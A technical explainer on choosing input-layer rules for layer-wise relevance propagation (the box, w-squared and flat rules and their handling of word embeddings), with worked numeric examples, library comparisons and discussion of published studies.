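With limits of 0 and 1, the first input appears to count against the neuron because it lies half a unit below the assumed minimum. The second input receives all the relevance. With limits of 0 and 255, the second input receives almost all of it, as happens whenever only the upper limit is far too high. The first input's relevance still has the wrong sign, but it would be too small to see in a heatmap.

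All three rows add up to 1 because conservation holds even when the limits are wrong, so checking the sum does not reveal this mistake.

The errors can also be far larger. If the neuron has a bias of 2 and an input of $(-0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, its activation is 1. With limits of 0 and 1, the terms are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero, so only the stabiliser prevents division by zero. At Zennit's default stabiliser of one millionth, the relevances are −1,000,000, 500,000 and 500,000. The correct limits avoid this problem because they give terms of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 3.

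The GitHub discussion *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps* is about heatmaps that collapse into a few extreme spots. A Zennit maintainer wrote there that they had seen the same instability when the box limits were much lower than those of the data. This may be because an upper limit below the actual pixel values makes some terms in the denominator negative, so they can cancel the others. Lowering only the lower limit should not cause the instability, since that can only enlarge the denominator.

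Three checks cover most mistakes:

- **The box.** Compare the smallest and largest value in each channel with that channel's limits. Then preprocess an all-black and an all-white image, which should land exactly on the limits if the normalisation treats every pixel position alike. The second test also finds limits that are too wide, such as −3 and 3 for ImageNet, which the other checks miss. Values slightly outside the box can come from bicubic resizing, which may overshoot if the code does not clip the result.
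- **The sign.** Set the relevance of every first-layer neuron to 1 and run only the box rule. No input should receive negative relevance beyond rounding error. A full heatmap is a poor test, because rules higher up can produce negative relevance of their own. In Montavon's heatmap for a photograph of a castle, a traffic sign appears as evidence against "castle" even though the limits are correct.
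- **The sum.** Compare the total over the inputs with the total over the first-layer neurons. The class score is the wrong thing to compare with, since other layers may have lost relevance on the way down. This check finds mishandled biases, padding errors, mixed-up signs and denominators near zero. A script in the GitHub discussion prints the sum at each layer, which should stay at 1, together with the gap between the largest and smallest relevance. The gap is useful because enormous positive and negative values can cancel in the sum.

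Relevance can appear on a black background even when the limits are correct. In Montavon's digit heatmaps, two bars beside a "3" receive positive relevance, and he explains that the digit would probably become an "8" if those pixels were different.

### Carrying the limits through a non-linear input map

The procedure of converting the two ends of the range works when preprocessing treats each channel separately and never reverses the order of values. Xiong and colleagues had a harder case. Their classifier is a hyperbolic neural network, which computes in a curved space where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. It sorts CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, into ten classes. The network normalises each pixel's three colour values, multiplies them by 0.25 to get a vector $v$, and moves that vector into the curved space with an exponential map:

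$$s = \frac{\sinh \lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

The researchers carry the colour range from 0 to 1 through all three steps and use the resulting box for every image.

The map multiplies each colour channel by a factor that depends on all three, so black and white no longer give all the limits. With the paper's normalisation constants, the red coordinate is −0.555 for a black pixel and −0.567 for a pure cyan pixel, which has no red but full green and blue. A box built from black and white alone would leave the cyan pixel just outside. For this map, converting the eight colours in which every channel is fully on or fully off, then taking the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, gives all the limits.

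The first convolution also takes as input a "time coordinate", $\tau = \sqrt{1 + \lVert p \rVert^2}$, which the network computes from the 27 colour coordinates of each 3-by-3 patch $p$. Xiong and colleagues derive its limits from those of the colours. The time coordinate is 1 for a patch of exactly average colour and about 3.3 for a white one. Its lower limit is therefore above zero, which violates a condition in the original proof of conservation. A positive weight on this coordinate also acts partly like a positive bias. The box rule gives the time coordinate a share of the relevance, and the method then distributes that share among the patch's colour coordinates in proportion to their squares. If all the colour coordinates are zero, the method records the share as unassigned.

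The exponential map needs its own rule before the relevance reaches the pixels. The paper's recommended version passes each colour's relevance through unchanged. In a test on 512 photographs, keeping only the pixels that this version ranked highest preserved the predictions better than keeping those ranked highest by any other method tested. But removing those pixels damaged the predictions slightly less than removing random ones. The main alternative used the same box, so the experiment provides little evidence about which limits to choose.

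## The w-squared rule for real-valued inputs without limits

Many inputs, such as the voltage from an electrode, a company's yearly profit or one coordinate of a word embedding, have no lowest or highest possible value. The box rule then has no corner to search toward. But every root point is a possible input, including the nearest one. Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest one, which gives the w-squared rule. In 2025, *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* still listed it as the rule for real-valued inputs.

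### The nearest root

With three inputs, a neuron's roots fill a plane, and the shortest path to a plane is perpendicular to it. The weight vector has this direction, since moving within the plane leaves the weighted sum unchanged. It is also the neuron's gradient, so the search runs straight downhill. Putting $v_i = w_{ij}$ into the general formula for a search direction gives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{S_j}\,R_j$$

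where $S_j$ is the sum of neuron $j$'s squared weights. Adding up these amounts over all first-layer neurons gives $R_i$.

The example neuron has weights $(2, -1, 1)$, inputs $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$ and an activation of 1.5. Its squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, so the step length is $1.5/6 = 0.25$ and the root is

$$(0.5, -0.5, 0) - 0.25 \times (2, -1, 1) = (0,\ -0.25,\ -0.25)$$

The relevances are $(1.0, 0.25, 0.25)$. The second and third inputs receive the same amount because their weights have the same size.

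The shares are never negative because the weights are squared, and they add up to one unless all the neuron's weights are zero. The bias can have either sign, because a line along the weight vector always meets the plane of roots. If the inputs have limits, however, the root may lie outside them. With a bias of 5, the example neuron's nearest root is $(-1.67, 0.58, -1.08)$, which is possible for three voltages but not for three pixels between −1 and 1.

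Even the shortest step can leave the region where the whole network is linear, as it did for some inputs in the test by Sixt and Landgraf.

### Where the input values go

The formula contains no $x_i$, although the input values affect the root. Each input differs from its root value by $t\,w_{ij}$, where the step length $t$ depends on the inputs only through the activation. Because $t$ is the same for all of a neuron's inputs, it cancels when the rule computes their shares.

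For example, the inputs $(0, 0, 1.5)$ also give an activation of 1.5. LRP-0 would assign all the relevance to the third input. If $R_j$ is still 1.5, the w-squared rule again returns $(1.0, 0.25, 0.25)$, so two thirds of the relevance goes to the first input, even though its value is zero. This makes sense if zero has no special meaning, since lowering the first input is the most efficient way to switch the neuron off. But it describes the input poorly if zero means that something is absent.

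Explanations still vary between predictions because the relevance $R_j$ of each first-layer neuron varies. Suppose a second neuron has weights $(0, 1, 3)$, which give fixed shares of 0, 10% and 90%. If the first neuron has a relevance of 0.3 and the second 1.2, the inputs receive $(0.2, 0.17, 1.13)$. Every explanation is a sum of these fixed patterns, each scaled by its neuron's relevance. In a convolutional layer, each filter adds its pattern at every position where it has relevance to redistribute, which helps to explain why Montavon and colleagues' digit heatmaps look blurred under this rule.

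Older importance measures, such as the one Garson published in 1991, lack the factor $R_j$ and rank the features once for the whole model. They also use absolute weights instead of squares, which would give the example neuron's inputs 50%, 25% and 25%. The box rule approaches the same shares as its limits widen.

Absolute weights also correspond to a nearest root, but with a different definition of distance:

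| What counts as distance | Relevances of the example neuron |
|---|---|
| Largest change in any one input | (0.75, 0.375, 0.375) |
| Euclidean distance (w-squared rule) | (1.0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Sum of the changes in all inputs | (1.5, 0, 0) |

In the last row, the shortest way to the root is to change only the input with the largest weight. The inputs being unbounded is no reason to prefer any of the three distances, but the Euclidean one is conventional and easy to compute.

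### Computing the shares once

The algorithm needs only the weights and the relevances of the first-layer neurons. With one row of `W` per input and one column per neuron, it is:

```
V = W * W                            # square each weight
N = V / (sum of V over the inputs)   # shares: compute once, then store

R_input = N @ R                      # one matrix product per heatmap
```

The first two lines use neither the image nor the relevances, so a program can reuse `N` until somebody retrains the network. For a convolution, the program can compute the denominators by passing an input of ones through the layer with squared weights and no bias. It then divides each neuron's relevance by its denominator and sends the result back through the same squared weights. If the layer pads the input with zeros, the padded positions add nothing to the denominators, so no relevance is lost at the border.

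Batch normalisation needs less care with the w-squared rule than with the box rule, because it multiplies all of a neuron's weights by one factor, which cancels from the shares even when it is negative.

### Shares that depend on units

The main practical weakness of the rule is that the share of relevance each input receives depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a length in centimetres with weight 2 and a voltage with weight 1. The squared weights are 4 and 1, so the length receives 80% of the relevance and the voltage 20%. Recording the length in millimetres instead makes its values ten times larger, so its weight must fall to 0.2 to keep the neuron's output the same. The squared weights are then 0.04 and 1, and the length receives only about 4% of the relevance.

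Changing an input's units changes what the w-squared rule treats as "nearest", even though the function stays the same. Euclidean distance treats a one-unit change in any input as equally large, even when the units can't be compared, as with millimetres and volts. LRP-0 does not have this problem, because the product of input and weight stays the same. The box rule also avoids it, because its limits change along with the units. Adding a constant to an input changes LRP-0's results but does not affect the w-squared rule.

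The usual remedy for tables and sensor data is to standardise each feature before training, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For a network that somebody has already trained on raw values, the same correction can go into the rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_i^2 w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} \sigma_{i'}^2 w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

This is the search direction $v_i = \sigma_i^2 w_{ij}$, which leads to the nearest root when distance is in standard deviations. Changing the units no longer affects the result. (Retraining on standardised data may give somewhat different shares, because the scale of the inputs also affects what a network learns.)

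Correcting for the scale of the inputs can change the relevance scores greatly. Suppose a neuron in a credit model has a weight of 0.05 per year of age and 0.00002 per dollar of income, and the standard deviations are 15 years and 30,000 dollars. With the raw weights, income receives about one six-millionth of the relevance and age receives the rest. If each weight is first multiplied by its input's standard deviation, age receives 61% and income 39%.

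If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's corrected share is the fraction of the variance in the neuron's weighted sum that comes from that feature. This fraction describes the whole dataset, so it can mislead about an individual. A yes-or-no feature that is true for 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for one that is true for half of them. With equal weights, the rare feature receives only 4% as much relevance as the common one, even for a person whose prediction depends on it.

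Features that already share a unit may work better with a common scale. Dividing each accelerometer axis by its own standard deviation, for example, magnifies the noise on an axis whose signal barely varies. The choice hardly matters for colour photographs, because the three channels have almost equal standard deviations.

### When a weight is there to cancel noise

Standardising does not help with correlated inputs, which are the basis of the main theoretical objection to the rule. In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues proposed judging search directions by a model of the data:

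$$x = a\,s + A\,n + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the signal a neuron detects, and the vector $a$, called the pattern, describes how the inputs change as the signal gets stronger. The columns of $A$ are directions in which structured noise $n$ moves the inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. To recover the signal, a neuron needs weights that respond to $a$ but cancel every direction in $A$. Its weight vector therefore depends on the noise as well as the signal and may not point along the pattern, although the w-squared rule assumes it does.

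*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two inputs, which we can picture as microphones. The first records a voice plus a hum, and the second records only the hum. A neuron with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the hum, leaving only the voice. The w-squared rule gives each microphone half the relevance, although the second never picks up the voice.

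If the voice is 0.5 and the hum is 2, the inputs are $(2.5, 2)$ and the nearest root is $(2.25, 2.25)$, a possible recording with no voice and a slightly louder hum. Removing the voice without changing the hum gives the root $(2, 2)$ instead, and a search in that direction gives all the relevance to the first microphone. LRP-0 gives 2.5 and −2, so the hum dominates both values and cancels only when they are added.

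The second microphone is what statisticians call a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) analyses a two-class problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, and shows that the point on the decision boundary closest to an input differs from that input in both features. The w-squared rule is based on the same search for the closest point. In one of the paper's illustrated settings, with a noise correlation of 0.8, the rule would give the suppressor 51% of the relevance. Standardising the inputs would reduce this to 22%.

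*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) turns the complaint into a requirement that a feature count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The w-squared rule cannot meet this requirement, since every input with a non-zero weight to a neuron receives a share of that neuron's relevance. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the point to the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The heatmap drew attention to the tag, but establishing that the tag was associated with horses required a separate look at the data.

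As an alternative, Kindermans and colleagues proposed learning the pattern from data. Their a-rule measures how each input varies with the neuron's weighted sum $z_j$ across the dataset:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_i, z_j)}{\mathrm{var}(z_j)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,R_j$$

The products $a_{ij} w_{ij}$ add up to one for each neuron. They do not depend on units, because rescaling $x_i$ multiplies $a_{ij}$ and divides $w_{ij}$ by the same factor. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the a-rule gives the same shares as the w-squared rule with standard deviations included, so the two rules differ only when inputs are correlated. A drawback of the a-rule is that a share can be negative, which happens when an input tends to rise with the neuron's sum despite having a negative weight.

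The evidence that the a-rule gives better heatmaps is mixed. The 2016 paper compared two variants on noisy handwritten digits. The a⁺-rule gives relevance only to active inputs, and the w⁺-rule is the w-squared rule without inputs that are exactly zero. Both degraded less than LRP-0 as the noise increased. The w⁺-rule spread positive relevance over the entire image, while the a⁺-rule concentrated it on the centre, where the digits vary. But the researchers judged heatmaps from one small network by eye, and called the evaluation preliminary.

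The 2017 paper includes larger tests on the photograph classifier VGG-16. In one, the researchers removed each neuron's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. Removing the signal along the weight vector eliminated little more of the information in the higher layers than removing it along a random direction. It did eliminate some of the information in the first layer, and Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights there resemble the patterns. This is the best available reply to the objection, because the w-squared rule is normally used only in the first layer.

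In their other test, they filled the most relevant patches of each photograph with the patches' own average colour and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The linear learned pattern did worse than the weight direction. A version with separate patterns for when a neuron is on and off did best by a large margin. The test used each method throughout the network, so it does not show how each would perform as an input rule alone. Learning the patterns also took three to four hours on four graphics processors and used half of the ImageNet training photographs, whereas the w-squared rule needs no data.

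Whether a suppressor should receive relevance also depends on the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about Shapley values, another way of dividing up a prediction. An engineer who wants to know which microphones the system needs should see relevance on the second one, because the output would be wrong if it broke, but someone trying to locate the speaker should not. This argument only partly defends the w-squared rule, because changing an input's units alters the rule's shares even though the model computes the same function.

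### An application to game-playing agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the w-squared rule in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study agents that learn from rewards. They trained agents on four Atari games, on custom versions of Pong, and on tasks in which a simulated arm presses buttons or steers a toy car. For each agent, they added up the relevance on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and tracked these totals during training.

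The w-squared rule assumes inputs without limits, but the game-playing agents see four successive frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels, whose values have known limits. The box rule would have fitted these inputs. The researchers note that the pixels are never negative when they explain their rule for the higher layers, but they use the w-squared rule at the first layer in every experiment.

How much the box rule would have helped depends heavily on the game's colours. Suppose a neuron reads one patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 equal positive weights, and a white ball fills one pixel. The w-squared rule gives the ball 1/64 of the neuron's relevance, or 1.6%, wherever it is in the patch. The box rule gives the ball all of the relevance on a black background, but only 4.5% on a background one third of the way from black to white. In the researchers' own comparison on Pong, LRP with the w-squared rule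 still put more relevance on the objects than three other methods did, each of which left over 60% on the background.

Fixed shares also favour large objects, which cover more pixels. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it received substantially more relevance even before training began. They limited the influence of object size by using the same set of frames throughout training and for every agent.

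The main finding about the game Breakout probably does not depend on the input rule. LRP assigned about 60% of the relevance to the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from stored experience, and about 20% for A2C and PPO, which do not. Recolouring the bricks ruined the scores of DQN and QR-DQN but barely affected those of A2C and PPO. The difference in relevance also appeared with the three other methods. The exact percentages are more likely to depend on the input rule.

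In the arm tasks, the agents also receive joint angles, velocities and accelerations. These can be negative and have no obvious limits, so the w-squared rule is a more natural choice. The network processes vision and the other senses in separate branches. The rule conserves relevance, so the total for each branch is fixed before the last step and doesn't depend on the input rule or the units.

Comparisons within a branch are less reliable. Beylier and colleagues report that relevance shifted from accelerations to velocities during training, and they suggest that controlling speed had become more important. The units stayed the same, so they cannot have caused the shift on their own, but they do affect how much relevance each quantity receives at any moment, and thus how large the shift appears. With many neurons, a change of units could even reverse the trend, though it could not for a single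 neuron with two inputs, because each share then depends only on the ratio of the weights.

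## The flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly

The w-squared rule ignores the input values. The flat rule ignores the weights as well, and gives every input of a neuron the same share:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j}\,R_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. The example neuron has three inputs and a relevance of 1.5, so each input receives 0.5.

The flat rule conserves relevance whatever the bias, and it can't divide by zero. Zennit's reference pages describe it as the w-squared rule with all parameters set to one. Taken literally, that would include the bias, so a neuron that reads a 3-by-3 colour patch would divide by 28 instead of 27 and lose 3.6% of its relevance. RelevancePropagation.jl's *API Reference*, the manual of an LRP library for the Julia language, describes the rule more precisely, with weights of one and a bias of zero.

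*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists both the flat rule and the w-squared rule for the bottom layers of agents that play Atari games. The black background of a game reaches the network as zeros, so the rule used in the higher layers would have given it no relevance, but the flat and w-squared rules can both give it some.

### The search direction behind equal shares

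In the general formula, input $i$ receives a share proportional to $v_i w_{ij}$. The shares are equal only if this product is the same for every input, which requires the search direction

$$v_i = \frac{1}{w_{ij}}$$

or a multiple of it. For the example neuron, that is $(0.5, -1, 1)$. The step length is 0.5, and the root is $(0.25, 0, -0.5)$, which is further from the input than the roots of the other rules:

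| Rule | Relevances | Root point | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1.0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| Box | (0.818, 0.409, 0.273) | (0.091, −0.091, −0.273) | 0.64 |
| w-squared | (1.0, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, −0.25, −0.25) | 0.61 |
| Flat | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, −0.5) | 0.75 |

The direction is a bigger problem than the distance, because it makes the largest changes to the inputs that affect the neuron least. If the third weight were 0.01 instead of 1, the activation would still be 1.5, but the root would move to $(0.25, 0, -50)$, and no pixel can have a value of −50. If the weight were zero, the direction would not exist, but the rule would still give that input a third of the relevance. For example, an edge detector with weights $(-1, 0, 1)$ passes a third of its relevance to a middle pixel that has no effect on it.

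The flat rule's root is the nearest one if distance means the change in the inputs' contributions to the neuron's sum. At that root, the three contributions have gone from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so each has fallen by 0.5. But this measure of distance differs from neuron to neuron and serves only to cancel the weights, so it provides no independent reason to use the rule. The actual reasons concern how coarse a heatmap should be.

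### A workaround from older image classifiers

The flat rule comes from classifiers that described a photograph with local descriptors instead of learning their first layer. Each descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises one patch of the photograph. A common descriptor, SIFT, divides its patch into a 4 by 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell. A Fisher vector model combines all the descriptors of a photograph into one long vector and classifies that vector.

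LRP can carry the score of such a model back to the individual descriptors. Going from descriptors to pixels is harder, because a descriptor compresses its patch and its numbers generally have no clear relation to single pixels. Early LRP studies therefore spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* gives the flat rule for this step in Fisher vector models. One of these models was a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, and a coarse heatmap was evidently good enough to expose the tag.

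Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, turned this workaround into a setting users can choose. They define a cut-off point in the classifier. Relevance follows the classifier's computation above that point and depends only on the receptive fields below it, meaning which pixels feed into each unit. Descriptors make a cut-off necessary, but in a neural network it is optional and amounts to replacing all the weights below that point with flat ones.

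Bach and colleagues moved the cut-off in both directions. For the Fisher vector model, they used the known layout of SIFT to spread the relevance of each of the 16 cells over its own part of the patch, which made the heatmaps 16 times finer. For a neural network, they made the heatmaps coarser by averaging over the first convolutional layer. The finer maps showed that the Fisher vector model mostly recognised chairs by the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to see in the coarse ones. The coarse maps were better for seeing which part of a picture a model relies on most. They suggest combining the two in medicine, using a coarse map to find malignant tissue in a large image and a fine one to check the classifier's decision. They based these observations on example heatmaps, without any measurements.

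### A blur over the first layer's relevance

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of the image. If the filters move one pixel at a time, the flat rule becomes a moving average. For example, with filters three pixels wide, each pixel in a row receives the average relevance of the three filter positions that cover it.

Each position usually has many filters, often 64. Since the shares do not depend on the weights, a filter that responds to vertical edges and one that responds to red patches contribute to the heatmap in the same way. A program can therefore add up the relevance of all the neurons at a position and blur the resulting map once. The three colour channels also receive identical relevance, so the heatmap contains no information about colour.

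Averaging also cancels relevance of opposite sign. Suppose two neighbouring neurons in a row have relevances of 3 and −3 and the others have none. With filters of width 3, the two pixels in the middle receive $1 - 1 = 0$, the pixel to their left receives 1, and the pixel to their right receives −1. The total is still zero, but the strong local contrast is now much weaker.

Using the rule in two layers applies the blur twice. Take a second-layer neuron with a relevance of 1, and let both layers have width 3:

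1. The neuron gives 1/3 to each of the three first-layer neurons that it reads.
2. Each of those gives a third of its share, or 1/9, to each of three pixels.
3. The three groups of pixels overlap. One first-layer neuron reaches each outermost pixel, two reach the next ones, and all three reach the centre.

The five pixels receive

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\,(1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1)$$

Each layer shares relevance evenly, but the pixels receive unequal amounts. The difference is larger in two dimensions, where the centre of the 5-by-5 patch gets 1/9 of the relevance and each corner gets 1/81. A third layer gives $(1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1)/27$, and further layers bring the profile closer to a bell curve. Spreading the relevance over the whole receptive field in one step, as the early studies did with descriptors, would give each of the five pixels 1/5. The two procedures agree only when a single layer lies below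 the cut-off.

### Borders and strides

With zero padding, a filter at the edge of the image reads fewer real pixels than one in the middle. RelevancePropagation.jl defines $n_j$ as the number of inputs connected to the neuron, which leaves out the padding. With filters of width 3 and one zero at each end, the outermost neuron reads two pixels and gives each of them half. No relevance is lost, but the heatmap becomes uneven at the border. If every first-layer neuron has a relevance of 1, the pixels receive, from the edge inward,

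$$0.83,\quad 1.17,\quad 1,\quad 1,\ \dots$$

In two dimensions, the corner pixel gets 0.69 and its diagonal neighbour 1.36. Dividing by the full filter size everywhere avoids the bright second row but loses relevance at the border.

Some networks add zero padding in a separate layer before the convolution. The flat rule then treats the padded positions as ordinary inputs and gives them equal shares of relevance. Zennit uses the normal gradient for constant padding, which discards their shares, so relevance is lost at the border even though the flat rule itself conserves it.

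Large strides can leave a grid pattern in the heatmap. CaffeNet, an early photograph classifier, has first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels that move four pixels at a time. Along a row, three filter positions cover each of three successive pixels and two cover the fourth, and this repeats across the image. Even if the first-layer relevance is uniform, the heatmap shows a grid of thin dark lines, and the pixels where two lines cross receive 4/9 as much relevance as those between the lines. Dividing the heatmap by the one that uniform relevance produces would remove the grid, but the pixel relevances would no longer add up to the score.

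The flat rule produces no grid pattern when the stride divides the filter width, as with the 8-by-8 filters and stride of 4 in the standard Atari network. Each pixel then falls under two filter positions in each direction, except near the border. But all the pixels in each 4-by-4 block receive the same relevance, so a heatmap of an 84-by-84 screen has a resolution of only 21 by 21.

### Fully connected first layers

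The wider the filter, the stronger the blur. In a fully connected layer, every neuron reads the entire input, so each of the $d$ inputs receives

$$R_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j R_j$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so every input gets the same relevance. If the total relevance is 10 and the input is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, every pixel gets about 0.013, regardless of the digit or what the network has learned. Montavon and colleagues used this uniform heatmap to show how little conservation guarantees.

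Bach and colleagues call the result meaningless and suggest that the w-squared rule might work better there, since it at least distributes relevance according to the weights. The digit experiments by Montavon and colleagues support this. Their one-layer detector had 400 neurons that each read all 1,568 pixels of a two-digit image, and the w-squared rule still put most of the relevance on the digit the network was supposed to detect. The flat rule would have given both digits and the background the same value.

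Software does not always prevent the mistake of applying the flat rule to a fully connected first layer. Zennit's ready-made rule combination `EpsilonPlusFlat` applies the flat rule to the first linear layer, whether it is convolutional or fully connected. On a fully connected network, it returns a uniform map without an error. RelevancePropagation.jl has a combination with the same name, but it uses the flat rule only if the first layer is a convolution and uses LRP-ε if that layer is fully connected. The two libraries can therefore return completely different heatmaps for the same network.

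Convolutions can have the same problem along one dimension of the data. Suppose a network takes brain recordings from 64 electrodes as input, and each first-layer filter covers all the electrodes for a short stretch of time. The flat rule then shows which moments were relevant but gives every electrode the same relevance.

### Shifting the input

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, say that the flat rule makes the decomposition invariant to translations in the input domain. This is correct if a translation means a shift of the pixel scale, even one that differs from pixel to pixel, such as the hidden cat that Kindermans and colleagues added to images of digits. Changing the units of an input doesn't affect the decomposition either.

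The flat rule passes these tests because it uses no information about the input or the weights. A uniform heatmap would pass them too, so passing them is weak evidence that the rule explains anything.

A translation can also mean moving the picture sideways, and the flat rule does not guarantee invariance to that. With a stride of 1, the blur moves along with the first-layer relevance, but whether that relevance moves with the picture depends on the layers above. With a stride of 4, moving a photograph by one pixel changes the input to every filter.

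### Using the rule in several layers

Lower resolution can be useful when comparing networks. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) examines four networks that estimate age and gender from photographs of faces. The filters in their bottom layers range in size from 2 to 11 pixels. Filter size affects how fine-grained a heatmap looks, and a reader could mistake this for a difference in what the networks have learned. The researchers therefore spread relevance uniformly in some of the lower layers, so that all the heatmaps would have comparable granularity.

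The match can only be approximate. Five layers of width 3 reach the same 11 pixels as one layer of width 11, but they put 21% of the relevance on the central pixel of a row instead of 9%. Pooling layers shrink the image between convolutions, so the reach grows faster. In VGG-16, the first three convolutional layers and the pooling layer among them reach 10 pixels.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the number of flat layers to control the scale of an explanation. They explained VGG-16's score for "tiger cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog without the flat rule, with it in the three lowest convolutional layers, and with it in all convolutional and pooling layers. The highlighted area grew from the pattern of the fur to the general region of the cat. They compare the last version to Class Activation Mapping, a method that enlarges the network's final feature maps to the size of the image,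 but point out that LRP can also show negative relevance.

This version locates the cat even though each position in the final 7-by-7 map reaches an area 212 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. Stacked blurs concentrate relevance near the centre of that area, and about two thirds of it lands within 28 pixels of the centre along each axis.

Above the first layer, however, a zero does mean that a pattern is absent, and the flat rule still gives an inactive neuron the same share as an active neighbour. Suppose a second-layer neuron takes input from three first-layer neurons with activations of 0, 0 and 6, and all the filters have width 3. If the active neuron's weight is positive, the z-plus rule gives it all the relevance. With the flat rule in both layers, a third of the relevance ends up on two pixels that are not inputs to the active neuron. The weights in the flat layers do not affect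 how the relevance spreads, so the heatmap provides no evidence about what those layers compute.

That loss matters most when the evidence is small. *Focused LRP* (Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert, 2021) explains a network that detects morphed passport photographs, which blend two faces so that both people can use the same document. The aim is to show a human inspector precisely which pixels contain visible traces of the blending. But the paper follows Kohlbrenner and colleagues in using the flat rule in the first two convolutional layers. In its network, VGG-A, these layers and the pooling between them spread relevance over areas up to 8 pixels wide. An example for the same architecture in RelevancePropagation.jl uses the flat rule in four convolutional layers, which increases the spread to up to 26 pixels.

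Seibold and colleagues compared their method with ordinary LRP and with gradient-based sensitivity maps by replacing the most relevant pixels with those of a genuine photograph and measuring how the detector's output changed. They spread relevance evenly at the bottom of the network for the sensitivity maps too, to prevent noisy results. Since all three methods used this step, the comparison doesn't show whether the flat rule helped or hid some of the traces.

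## Word embeddings and image patches as inputs

A neural network that processes text first replaces each word, or in many models each smaller token, with an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned from data. Words with similar uses get similar lists, but people usually can't interpret a single number. It has no natural limits, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the word lacks some property.

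Word embeddings seem to suit the w-squared rule, which handles unbounded inputs by ignoring their values. But text researchers mostly use LRP-0 or LRP-ε, and in many current networks the choice of rule doesn't change the explanation the reader sees.

### One score per word

Montavon and colleagues count word embeddings among the abstract spaces that people cannot interpret, unlike the sequence of words itself. Researchers therefore add up the relevance of a word's coordinates:

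$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the relevance of coordinate $i$ of the word at position $t$. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) and *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) use this plain sum.

LRP-0 also gives this sum if we treat the embedding lookup as a linear layer. The input to that layer is a list with a 1 for the actual word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. LRP-0 passes all the relevance to the actual word, which is reasonable because a zero in this list does mean that a word is absent.

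### Why the totals are often equal

Suppose that each first-layer neuron reads only one word. This is how a transformer works, the architecture behind current language models. Its first linear layers process each embedding separately, and information from different words mixes only afterwards, in a step called attention. Let $R_{j,t}$ be the relevance of neuron $j$ at word $t$. The word's total is then

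$$\sum_i R_{i,t} = \sum_i \sum_j R_{(i,t)\leftarrow(j,t)} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{(i,t)\leftarrow(j,t)} = \sum_j R_{j,t}$$

The first step writes out the relevance each coordinate receives, the second swaps the order of the sums, and the third uses conservation. The result depends only on the relevance arriving from the layer above, so every conservative input rule gives the word the same score. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry an embedding past a layer unchanged, but the relevance on these returns to the same word under any rule.

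The three inputs of the example neuron could be the coordinates of one word's embedding. LRP-0, the w-squared rule and the flat rule would then divide the neuron's relevance differently among the coordinates, but the word's score would be 1.5 under each rule.

Studies that apply LRP to language models usually stop the propagation at the embeddings and use no special input rule. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, apply LRP-ε to all linear layers and add up the relevance for each token. They found no visible noise in the language-model results, so they saw no need for another rule. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP-0 for the linear layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

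The totals can differ if a rule does not conserve relevance, as in Achtibat and colleagues' version of LRP-ε, which lets biases absorb some of it. If the example neuron has a bias of 0.5, its activation rises to 2. If its relevance is also 2, this version passes 1.5 to the word, while the w-squared and flat rules pass on all of it.

They can also differ if the score is not a plain sum. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) add up only the positive relevances. If LRP-0 splits a neuron's relevance of 1.5 into 2, −1 and 0.5, the word's score becomes 2.5. With the w-squared or flat rule it would still be 1.5, since neither produces negative shares.

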